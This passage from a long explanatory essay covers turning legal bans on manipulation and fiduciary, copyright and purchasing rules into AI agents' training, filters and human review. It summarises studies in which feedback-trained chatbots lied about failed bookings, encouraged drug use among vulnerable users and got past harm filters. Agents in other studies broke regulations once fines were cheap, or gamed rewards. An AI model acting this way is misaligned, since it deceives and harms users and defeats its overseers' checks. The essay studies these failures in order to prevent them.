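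In the Commission's examples, the ban can cover a companion chatbot that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, causing serious harms such as suicidal behaviour. It doesn't cover one whose human-like design makes users more engaged without causing unhealthy attachment. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission says that loneliness by itself is not such a situation, though Article 5(1)(a) may cover exploiting it. A developer who reads one evening's conversation with a lonely user may see only kindness, because the harm would develop over months.

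### Why rewards from users favour influence

Companies usually train such agents on approval or engagement because they can easily count thumbs-ups and minutes. These are proxies for whether the service is useful. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) point out that people presumably don't use Twitter to spend as much time as possible on it.

An agent can raise its approval by giving better service or by changing what users believe about the service. Suppose an agent tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. If 20% of users press thumbs-up when the agent admits the failure and 90% do when it claims success, training on this feedback teaches the agent to lie, because users respond immediately, before they discover the truth at the airport.

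An agent that plans ahead can also benefit from changing what users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available or because stronger tastes produce more engagement. For example, suppose a user watches chess videos for 30 minutes every evening. The same user would watch angry political videos for only 10 minutes an evening in the first week, but for 60 minutes an evening after that, having developed a taste for them. Over four weeks, the user would watch 840 minutes of chess or 1,330 minutes of politics. A recommender that maximized viewing time for the first evening alone would therefore choose chess, while one that maximized it over the four weeks would choose politics.

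Making agents short-sighted, which helped against price collusion, would therefore reduce manipulation too, but not eliminate it. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, even a recommender that considered only immediate engagement pushed users towards the same preferences as the far-sighted one, though less strongly. The booking agent doesn't need foresight to lie.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

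Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval leads to manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. It held short conversations with other language models, which played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method, then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They repeated this cycle until the reward stopped rising, using about 128,000 different starting situations divided among four settings.

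| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user tries something harmful and enjoys it | To leave out the negative consequences |
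| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles, even though the original model rarely behaved badly outside the advice setting and the training method found better-rewarded replies only through random variation in the model's output.

Most people in therapy would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users did. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

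A limit on average conduct, like the constraint in the sales example, would not prevent this. If the limit allowed harmful advice in 2% of conversations, the model could harm every vulnerable user and still comply. Standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. The Commission's willingness to consider particular individuals matters here because an average user would have received good advice.

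The researchers also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, but they improved the model's benchmark scores. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have underestimated the problem.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A regulator who looked in this reasoning for the system's "objective" would mostly find statements of concern for the user's welfare, sometimes alongside an open willingness to deceive the user. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

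The experiment is good evidence that training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how common it is. No real users took part, and the researchers call the feedback in their advice setting unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters. El and Zou's sales models were also small but seldom misrepresented the product. This may be because their simulated customers chose between whole pitches, whereas Williams and colleagues built settings in which harmful replies often earned the most approval. How much a current chatbot manipulates people probably depends on how often real users reward it for doing so, and neither experiment measured that.

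### Penalizing changes in preferences

One way to encode the ban is to penalize the agent when users' preferences move away from where they would otherwise have gone. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues do this for a recommender before its release. They train a model to infer users' preferences and predict how they change, using records of what earlier users saw and chose. They then simulate the same users with the new recommender and compare the resulting preference changes with a baseline they consider safe.

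The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, so that every change counts as suspicious. The alternative is "natural" change, which the researchers approximate by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. They measure the distance from the baseline as:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ ]

Here xₜ describes the item the user chooses at time *t*, uₜ the user's preferences under the new recommender, and vₜ the preferences they would have had under the baseline. All three are lists of numbers, and xₜ · uₜ is the value of the item to a person with preferences uₜ.

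In the chess video example, two numbers could describe how much the user likes chess and angry politics. Suppose they would naturally have become 0.7 and 0.3, but the recommender has made them 0.2 and 0.9. A political video is now worth 0.9 to the user and would otherwise have been worth 0.3, so it adds 0.6 to the distance. If the developer subtracts the whole distance from the reward, the agent earns 0.3 for the video. It would have earned 0.7 if it had left the user's tastes alone and recommended chess.

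With this full deduction, the agent is in effect rewarded according to the preferences users would have had without the agent. If the deduction were smaller, the agent would still gain some reward by changing users' preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. By their measure of unwanted change, the far-sighted recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one did 40% worse than the penalized one. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the penalized recommender was trained to do well on that measure, much as Byrd's trading agent was trained against its own detector.

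The formula also counts only the items that users choose. If a recommender showed only cooking videos, and the user lost interest in chess but liked cooking as much as before, the distance would be zero. The formula would not detect the booking agent's lie either, because the lie changes what the user believes about a ticket, not what the user wants.

The main objection is that people's preferences also change for good reasons. A maths tutor that gets a bored pupil interested in geometry has changed the pupil's preferences, so the formula would penalize the tutor. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalize some recommenders that are safe.

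A better baseline might help, but choosing one is a value judgment, as it was for Meta's housing ads. A world without the recommender could mean random videos, the newest videos first, a competitor's service or no service at all. People might become more extreme without a recommender, and that shift would then count as safe under the natural baseline. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. The pupil could then consent to becoming more interested in geometry. However, Carroll and colleagues note that a platform's interests may conflict with what its users ask for.

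### Ignoring reward that passes through beliefs

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) is based on the idea that an agent has less reason to change people's beliefs if it receives no credit for the results. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. One example is a person's political beliefs. Another is the market price of an asset, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

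The method starts from a diagram of causes. For a news recommender, it might contain two paths from an article to the reward:

- article → clicks today → reward
- article → reader's beliefs → clicks tomorrow → reward

The agent has an incentive to control the reader's beliefs because a path runs from its action through those beliefs to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove that path from the training calculation. The developer chooses a default action, such as showing a random article, and works out what the reader would believe after it. The developer then calculates the reward for each possible article as if the reader had those default beliefs.

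Suppose an inflammatory article gets 1 click today and changes the reader's beliefs, so that tomorrow's clicks rise from 2 to 6. A balanced article gets 2 clicks today and leaves tomorrow's at 2. Under ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the inflammatory article, which gets 7 clicks in total to the balanced article's 4. If training instead calculates tomorrow's clicks from the reader's default beliefs, the inflammatory article scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the balanced article still scores 4, so the agent learns to choose the balanced one.

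The agent may still change people's beliefs as a side effect. If the inflammatory article got 4 clicks today, it would score 6 and the agent would choose it, changing the reader's beliefs just as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if beliefs are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many sides. Stability is less plausible for the lonely user, who may hear mostly from the chatbot.

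This limitation matters legally because Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful effects as well as harmful objectives. A provider could show that its agent gained nothing from distorting users' decisions and still break the ban if the agent did distort them. That evidence might help show that the distortion was incidental, but the provider would also need to have taken precautions against serious harm.

Another practical difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person who reads an article today would click on tomorrow if the article hadn't changed their beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't measure such effects over more than one step. The developer therefore needs a causal model of the reader, and mistakes in that model will affect the agent's training.

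Teaching is an even greater problem for this method than for the preference penalty. A maths tutor earns its reward by changing what pupils know so that they give correct answers. If the developer removes that path, no lesson earns more than any other, and the tutor has nothing to learn. The developer could treat political beliefs as delicate and let the tutor change mathematical ones, but in many other subjects, such as history, a tutor has to change some beliefs that are also political.

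### Penalizing a manipulation score

A developer could also train a classifier to score conversations for manipulation and reduce the reward accordingly, as Byrd did with spoofing. This requires labelled examples but no baseline or causal diagram.

Williams and colleagues tried something similar. They had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation for harm and removed the ones it flagged from the training data. One version used a general question about harm, and another used a set of written principles. A third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. A fourth, the closest to a penalty, kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do.

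The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually have discovered the false claims, but they might never realize that a question about the weather hid a technical fault.

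In therapy and politics, the judge detected and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. In booking and advice, the judge often missed the harm. A stronger judge might do better, but the agent could still exploit whatever the judge missed, as with the dark-pattern classifier.

Even a perfect reader of a conversation couldn't tell from the text what the user would otherwise have decided, or whether the user was worse off six months later, and the AI Act makes both relevant. Labellers would also disagree about persuasion that works through emotion. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new but don't clearly manipulate them. The agent may learn to give dull health advice if labellers mark such pictures as manipulative, or that frightening people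 is acceptable if they don't.

To illustrate targeting, Williams and colleagues gave the trained model two users who were almost identical except for their character traits, and compared the replies. A developer could audit a chatbot the same way, much as Tran and Yu forced a price cut in a copied market. If the chatbot warns a confident user about drugs but encourages a dependent one, the comparison reveals targeting that the developer couldn't have proved from either conversation alone. Different replies alone don't prove manipulation, though, since a good maths tutor also explains fractions differently to a nervous pupil and a confident one.

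## Legal standards read by language models

Most of the methods so far replace the words of a prohibition with something narrower, such as a distance in metres or a score for patterns of orders. A language model can work with the words themselves. A developer can give it the statute, some court decisions and a description of what an agent did or plans to do, and ask whether the conduct is lawful. The answer can serve as a reward in training or as a check before the agent acts. Nobody then has to define "manipulation" or "due care" in advance, but the agent's conduct depends on the model's interpretation of those words.

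### From a standard to a policy update

Suppose a company trains an agent to give investment advice as a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first. The company turns this standard into a rubric, a list of questions that a second model uses to judge the advice. Did the advice leave the client enough cash? Did it disclose commissions? Was there a cheaper fund that served the same purpose? The agent writes several answers to the same client, and the second model scores each one between 0 and 1.

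Group relative policy optimization, a common training method for language models, then compares each score with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. Four answers that scored 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 would produce the same advantages, so the agent would learn to give the least bad advice even if the judge rated all of it a breach of duty. A developer might therefore also use the judge as a shield that blocks any answer below a fixed score.

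Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, applies this idea to general principles such as avoiding harm. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model criticizes and rewrites its own responses in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model judges which of two responses follows a principle better, and those judgments supply the reward for RL. The paper compares writing the principles to legislation, judging the responses to adjudication, and updating the model to enforcement. It also points out that no step checks whether the chosen principle applies to the situation.

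### Learning a standard from court decisions

The main argument for using legal standards is that courts have already applied them to thousands of situations. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) imagines an automated adviser that takes enormous risks when instructed to maximize a client's expected wealth at retirement. When instructed instead to maximize the chance of a comfortable minimum, it builds a fortune that exists only on paper, because selling the assets would collapse their price. Nay argues that no list of corrections could cover every such failure, but that an instruction to "serve as a fiduciary" would convey much of what courts have worked out about advisers' duties.

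To test whether models understood the standard, Nay started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. He used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to break each opinion into steps, each with a state, an action and a "legal reward", the court's view of that action. After filtering, just over 500 opinions remained. Nay then gave several models the states and actions and asked them to predict the rewards.

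Always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. A small model from 2020 scored 27%; it could score below half because it could also answer "unsure". Two later models, the second released in November 2022, scored 73% and 78%. Nay expected the trend to continue and proposed "reinforcement learning with legal feedback", which would base the reward on court decisions instead of the opinions of hired raters.

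The 78% score is weaker evidence than it looks. The model that earned it, text-davinci-003, had also written the labels, so part of the score may only reflect the model's consistency with itself. Paralegals had not yet checked the labels. Some descriptions also revealed the label. In Nay's sample case, about a bank's retirement plan, one action is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and a reader could guess its negative label without knowing any fiduciary law. Three of the six steps in the case also rest on what the plaintiffs alleged rather than what a court found.

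Court opinions are an unrepresentative sample of conduct because clients rarely sue over good advice. An agent trained on them would see few ordinary examples of an adviser doing the job well. Judges also often intentionally leave out parts of the reasoning behind their decisions, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

### Knowing the law and following it

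Models have become much better at legal questions since Nay's test. Lawfare reports that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning. On law school exams, GPT-3.5's best grade in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025.

Models can also resemble people in how they judge reasonable care. When jurors decide whether somebody was negligent for skipping a precaution, they care more about how common the precaution is than about its cost and effectiveness, though most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. Research by Yonathan Arbel, discussed at the workshop, found that language models share the jurors' tendency. This similarity is useful for predicting what a jury will decide, but less useful to a developer who wants an agent to take a cheap, effective precaution that nobody else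 in the industry takes.

A model that does well on a law exam may still break the law when it has a task to finish. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had agents based on eleven models choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 pictures were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted stock photographs matched to them in subject and quality. An agent could check a picture's copyright status in the file's metadata, and it could always complete the task lawfully.

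When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the agents chose copyrighted pictures about as often as human participants did. When the instructions said to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the humans to choose one. Agents based on open-weight models, which anyone can download, also committed more violations when the user was in a hurry and said not to worry about licences. Hui and colleagues excluded situations where fair use, the flexible US exception to copyright, might be a defence, so the agents faced a clear rule and a more sophisticated reading of copyright law would have made little difference.

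Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. A state regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from vendors with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. They then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, although five models still complied every time.

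The fine equalled the saving, so an agent that expected to escape the audit would come out ahead on average. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where fining parents for collecting children late led to more late collections, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. A penalty in a reward function is designed to work this way, as an amount the agent weighs against what it gains by breaking the rule. Training an agent with such a penalty might teach it to treat legal rules in general the same way, though Okamoto and colleagues did not test that.

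The models rarely overlooked the regulation, mentioning it in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Across the tests, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Those rates probably understate how law-abiding the models were, because the researchers counted choosing an uncertified vendor as noncompliance even when the prompt said the regulation was "not mandatory".

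Both studies suggest keeping the judge separate from the agent. A judge model that doesn't know the vendors' prices can't weigh savings against the regulation. It still has to interpret the regulation correctly, which was easy here because a vendor either had the certificate or didn't.

### Measuring disagreement between interpreters

When rules are vaguer, the model's interpretation can determine the outcome. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scenario in which it operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers had mentioned a lockdown for a deadly virus, and a couple now wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock the couple in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

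To measure how often such rules divide their readers, the researchers adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. They took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and asked five open-weight models whether the response in a scenario complied with a principle. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D(s) = − Σ over *y* of P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*)

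P(*y*) is the share of interpreters who reach the judgment *y* about scenario *s*. D is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios tested. The models disagreed in more than 85% of scenarios on the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". They mostly interpreted principles broadly. Because models disagree, a company could change what its rules mean in practice by switching to a different judge model, even if the wording stayed the same.

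He and colleagues tried two remedies from legal practice. One was to tell the models how to interpret the principles. They wrote twelve strategies based on methods courts use, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text (textualism) and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose (purposivism), and tested them on the five principles that divided the models most. Disagreement was usually highest, or nearly so, when the models had no strategy. How much a strategy helped depended on the principle, and only a few of the twelve helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

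The other remedy was to rewrite the principles, as a regulator might clarify a statute. One model acted as twelve interpreters by following each of the twelve strategies in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement among the interpreters. In one version, they trained the smaller model by RL, with one reward for agreement and another for staying close to the original text. The table shows the average disagreement over the 5,000 scenarios for the five principles they rewrote.

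| Original principle: the response must… | Disagreement | Rewritten principle: the response must… | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain anything that violates it | 0.051 |
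| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 87% on average. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each rewritten principle in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning.

### Whether agreement shows that a reading is correct

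The new wording about torture does seem to change the meaning, however. A conversation about baking a cake neither opposes torture nor promotes it, so interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it complies with the original principle, but it plainly complies with the rewritten one. If a user asked whether slavery was wrong and the chatbot answered neutrally, the answer would violate the original principle but might well satisfy the new one. The rewriting produced agreement partly by weakening a duty to oppose something into a duty not to support it.

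Low disagreement also doesn't show which way the interpreters agreed. The cake recipe does nothing to reduce global risks. If all twelve interpreters decided that it therefore broke the rewritten principle about threats to humanity, disagreement would be zero, but the principle would be useless for training a chatbot.

Agreement among interpreters is good evidence of correctness only when they make their mistakes independently. Five judges who are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong in about one case in 3,000 if their errors are unrelated, but in one case in five if they all make the same errors. The panel of five models came from only three families, and the twelve interpreters of the rewritten principles were a single model with different instructions. He et al. acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a reading matches what the rule's author meant.

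Disagreement is probably more informative. When capable models given the same statute and cases reach different answers, the legal question may be open, and the developer can send it to a lawyer or keep the agent away from the conduct in question. This wouldn't catch questions that all the models confidently get wrong.

### Checking the structure of a legal argument

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a reward that doesn't rely on a model's opinion. They take the idea from mathematics, where a language model writes a proof and a separate program checks every step. Here, the language model translates a legal provision into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for statutes, and a small program checks the result.

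A well-formed translation earns full marks if it passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentaries and worked examples, and partial credit if it fails some of them. Otherwise it earns nothing. This can work well for a purely computational law. For example, German law specifies how to count a period of one month from 31 January, and the checker can confirm that a program never produces a deadline earlier than the event that started the period.

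"Reasonable" and "disproportionate" can't be checked this way. For open-textured terms like these, Heydari and Leowald verify the structure of the argument but not its outcome. Their example is the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate activities that substantially affect trade between states. They list five relevant factors, such as whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate trade is too remote. The language model must classify each factor as supporting the regulation, opposing it or neutral, and write a justification. The checker confirms that the argument covers all five factors in the right order and doesn't contradict itself. The language model still determines whether growing a plant at home is "economic".

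This has an advantage over a single score from a judge model, because a reviewer can see where somebody had to use judgment. But a complete argument can still be a bad one. Suppose the headphone seller's agent had to justify its false scarcity pitch under the three-part US test for unfairness. It could write that the injury is small, that customers can avoid it by shopping elsewhere, and that faster sales keep prices down. A structural check would pass this argument because it addresses every part of the test. If the agent were also rewarded with the profit from each approved pitch, training would favour whatever premises got the pitch approved.

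Heydari and Leowald describe their reward as impossible to game "in the relevant sense", because the checker never rewards a step it can't certify. This is true of the deductions, but a model could still game the reward through its choice of premises. They designed the reward for models that analyse the law, which have less to gain from a particular answer than an agent that sells headphones.

Even the structure can involve a disputed reading of the law. Heydari and Leowald assume in their program that if an activity is not economic, the other factors can't justify the regulation. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court came close to saying this but declined to adopt a categorical rule. Heydari and Leowald accept that a program can encode the wrong rule and that the checker would then verify wrong conclusions. They have not yet tested their design against other systems.

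They also argue that open texture shrinks over time, using the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle under the park ban because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court has to treat a fast motorized scooter the same way. A child's tricycle poses no such danger, so the ban can't cover it. An ambulance involves a consideration no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision will bind later ones. On this view, each ruling moves some cases from the penumbra into the part a program can check.

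### Law-following AI

Some scholars want obedience to law to be a design requirement for AI agents in general. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. According to a summary in Lawfare, they prefer law to a list of moral principles because democratic legislatures made much of it, it comes from a recognized set of sources, it is usually more precise than morality, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. They consider the case strongest for agents that do the work of government officials, because officials are often hard to sue and an agent does not fear prison.

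The proposal treats such agents as "legal actors" with duties but no rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal analogues, including one in Spanish law. Some workshop participants worried that treating agents this way would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others doubted that a court could fairly decide whether an agent had broken a duty without giving it some rights, such as a right to appeal.

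*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) goes further and argues that law should act as a coach for AI systems as well as an umpire. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of a famous motor race, when rooms cost $1,000. The duty of loyalty in agency law would stop the assistant from choosing a worse room to earn the developer a higher commission. Methods for interpreting contracts would help it work out whether the user wants to be near the race, and criminal law would rule out hacking the hotel for a discount.

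Boeglin thinks models can learn law more easily than ethics because law has more worked examples and lawyers agree more. One piece of evidence for this agreement is that US appeal courts uphold more than 90% of the trial court decisions they review. But appeal courts often defer to the trial judge, so upholding a decision doesn't mean they would have reached it themselves.

Boeglin accepts the common objection that nobody could obey every law, and suggests that agents concentrate on serious risks of breaking laws that carry real sanctions and that authorities regularly enforce. O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, also did not argue that AI should follow all laws. That earlier version of the idea included a procedure for doubtful cases. The agent never does anything clearly illegal. If an act may be illegal, it gives a legal adviser, human or AI, all the facts, asks what consequences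 to expect, and weighs them against the benefit to its user. This procedure brings back the penalty method for cases where the law is vague. In the purchasing experiment, several models broke even a clear rule once they could weigh a small fine against a saving.

Strict obedience, the opposite policy, can make a law harsher than legislators intended, as with the automated speeding tickets. Lawfare identifies the same risk in comprehensive automated monitoring of privacy law online. Boeglin's focus on enforced laws avoids this risk, but it makes an agent's conduct depend on the priorities of whoever is in office. Such an agent might have stopped avoiding disparate impact in housing once HUD chose to prioritize intentional discrimination, even though the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still stood.

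Laws can also lag behind the society they govern. Boeglin replies that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, not to give AI different rules. A judge model adds to the delay because it has learned only from decisions made before its training ended. A developer can put a new statute in the prompt, but the model may still interpret it in light of older cases.

### Predictions and rulings

A judge model usually predicts what a court would decide, but a court does more than reveal an answer that already existed. When it rules on the ambulance in the park, it hears both sides, takes responsibility for the decision, gives reasons that a higher court can reject, and settles the matter for later cases, none of which a model's answer does. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law itself as a prophecy of what courts will do. On that view an accurate prediction is all an agent needs,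 but the view leaves out these other parts of a court's work.

Boeglin reasonably replies that the agent uses the law only to guide its own conduct and doesn't decide disputes that bind anyone else. A careful person also has to guess what a court would say, but a model's guess can affect far more people. If millions of people rely on agents that share one judge model, and that model classifies ambulances as prohibited in parks, nobody who depends on those agents can send one in. They would be living under a rule that no legislature passed, with no obvious way to appeal.

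Such a rule might also last for years without a judge ever considering it. In Horty's account, precedent narrows open texture when people do legally doubtful things and others take them to court. Agents that avoid everything a model predicts to be unlawful would cause fewer of these cases, so courts would have fewer chances to correct the model's guesses, including the one about the ambulance.

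## Human reviewers who can block an agent's acts

Sending doubtful cases to a person can catch a judge model's mistakes, such as the one about the ambulance. New salespeople similarly ask the legal department whether an offer is lawful. An agent can ask too, but it may act thousands of times a day, far more often than a legal department can answer.

### Approval, labels and correction

A reviewer can approve or block an act before the agent carries it out. If a lawyer reads the false scarcity pitch and blocks it, no customer hears it. This review can prevent even the first breach, but only if the lawyer recognizes the breach. The agent also has to wait for the lawyer's decision.

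Reviewers can also label acts as lawful or unlawful, and a developer can use the labels to train the agent or a classifier that checks the agent's acts. A week of labelling can affect millions of later decisions. But labelling an act that has already happened doesn't undo it, and the trained system may misjudge acts unlike the labelled ones.

People can also correct an agent after a customer complains or a court rules. This is too late for the customers already harmed, but the reviewer may have evidence that nobody had earlier, such as how much money those customers lost. A court's ruling also settles the legal question, which a lawyer's approval can't do.

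*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies human oversight by how closely people follow the system. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Reviewing overall performance is practical for large systems, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late. The outside firm that checked Meta's housing ads reviewed aggregate figures in this way. The book recommends combining all three kinds of oversight, with a person approving each decision that is high-value or affects vulnerable people.

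### Blocking moves in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment that combined approval with labelling. The researchers wanted an RL agent to learn a task without a single catastrophic mistake, even at the start of training. They used three Atari games and counted one event in each as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the full method |
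|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and saw each move before it took effect. If a move would have caused a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a shield, a neural network called the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions. It took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

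For comparison, the researchers penalized other agents for catastrophes without blocking them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, although in Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, this was apparently because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. A company that continues to train its agent may therefore need to keep the shield permanently.

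Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of Level 1, where it scored more points than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the Blocker's 20,000 training labels and retrained it, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been. A few wrong labels can apparently do a lot of damage when an agent gains from them. Such labels may be harder to correct for a vague legal prohibition, because lawyers may disagree about whether a sales pitch is unfair, while everyone agrees on whether Road Runner died.

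### The cost of collecting examples

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per decision, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ (rho) is the number of moves the person has to watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate that collecting the examples would take at least a year.

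The same formula gives a rough estimate of the time needed for legal review. Suppose one sales pitch in a hundred is unlawful and a lawyer needs five minutes to review each pitch. Finding 120 unlawful examples would take 1,000 hours, and longer if the agent broke the law less often. A developer could save time by having another model write unlawful pitches for the lawyer to label, but those might not resemble the agent's own.

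Robotics researchers have since developed the method further. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one later system treats a person's intervention as a negative reward, so it can learn even if the person's correction is clumsy. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do instead, while a person can still step in if needed.

### Why a legal breach is harder to spot

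The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up in Pong. Losing a point would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Many legal breaches are also hard to prevent at the last moment. A reviewer has no reason to block a spoofer's bid until the spoofer cancels it, and by then the bid has misled other traders.

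Other breaches take much longer to appear, as with the companion chatbot and the lonely user. A client may discover only at retirement that an adviser chose funds for the commissions they paid. A court may rule against the urgent headphone pitch years after a lawyer reasonably approved it.

The reviewer may also lack the relevant facts, such as whether stock records support the claim "only two left" or how another shop would respond to a discount. A company can show reviewers the agent's last fifty orders and the stock database, but each review then takes longer.

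Share trading is too fast for a person to review each order. Ashton doubts that a person could oversee a trading agent in real time, and Saunders and colleagues exclude inherently fast tasks. If an agent places ten orders a second and a reviewer needs 0.8 seconds for each, the agent will have eight more ready by the time the reviewer has checked one. Slowing the agent down wouldn't help, because its prices would be out of date. The check on each order therefore has to be automatic, but people can still approve a trading strategy before release, set limits on orders, investigate alerts and halt the agent.

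### Readers who disagree

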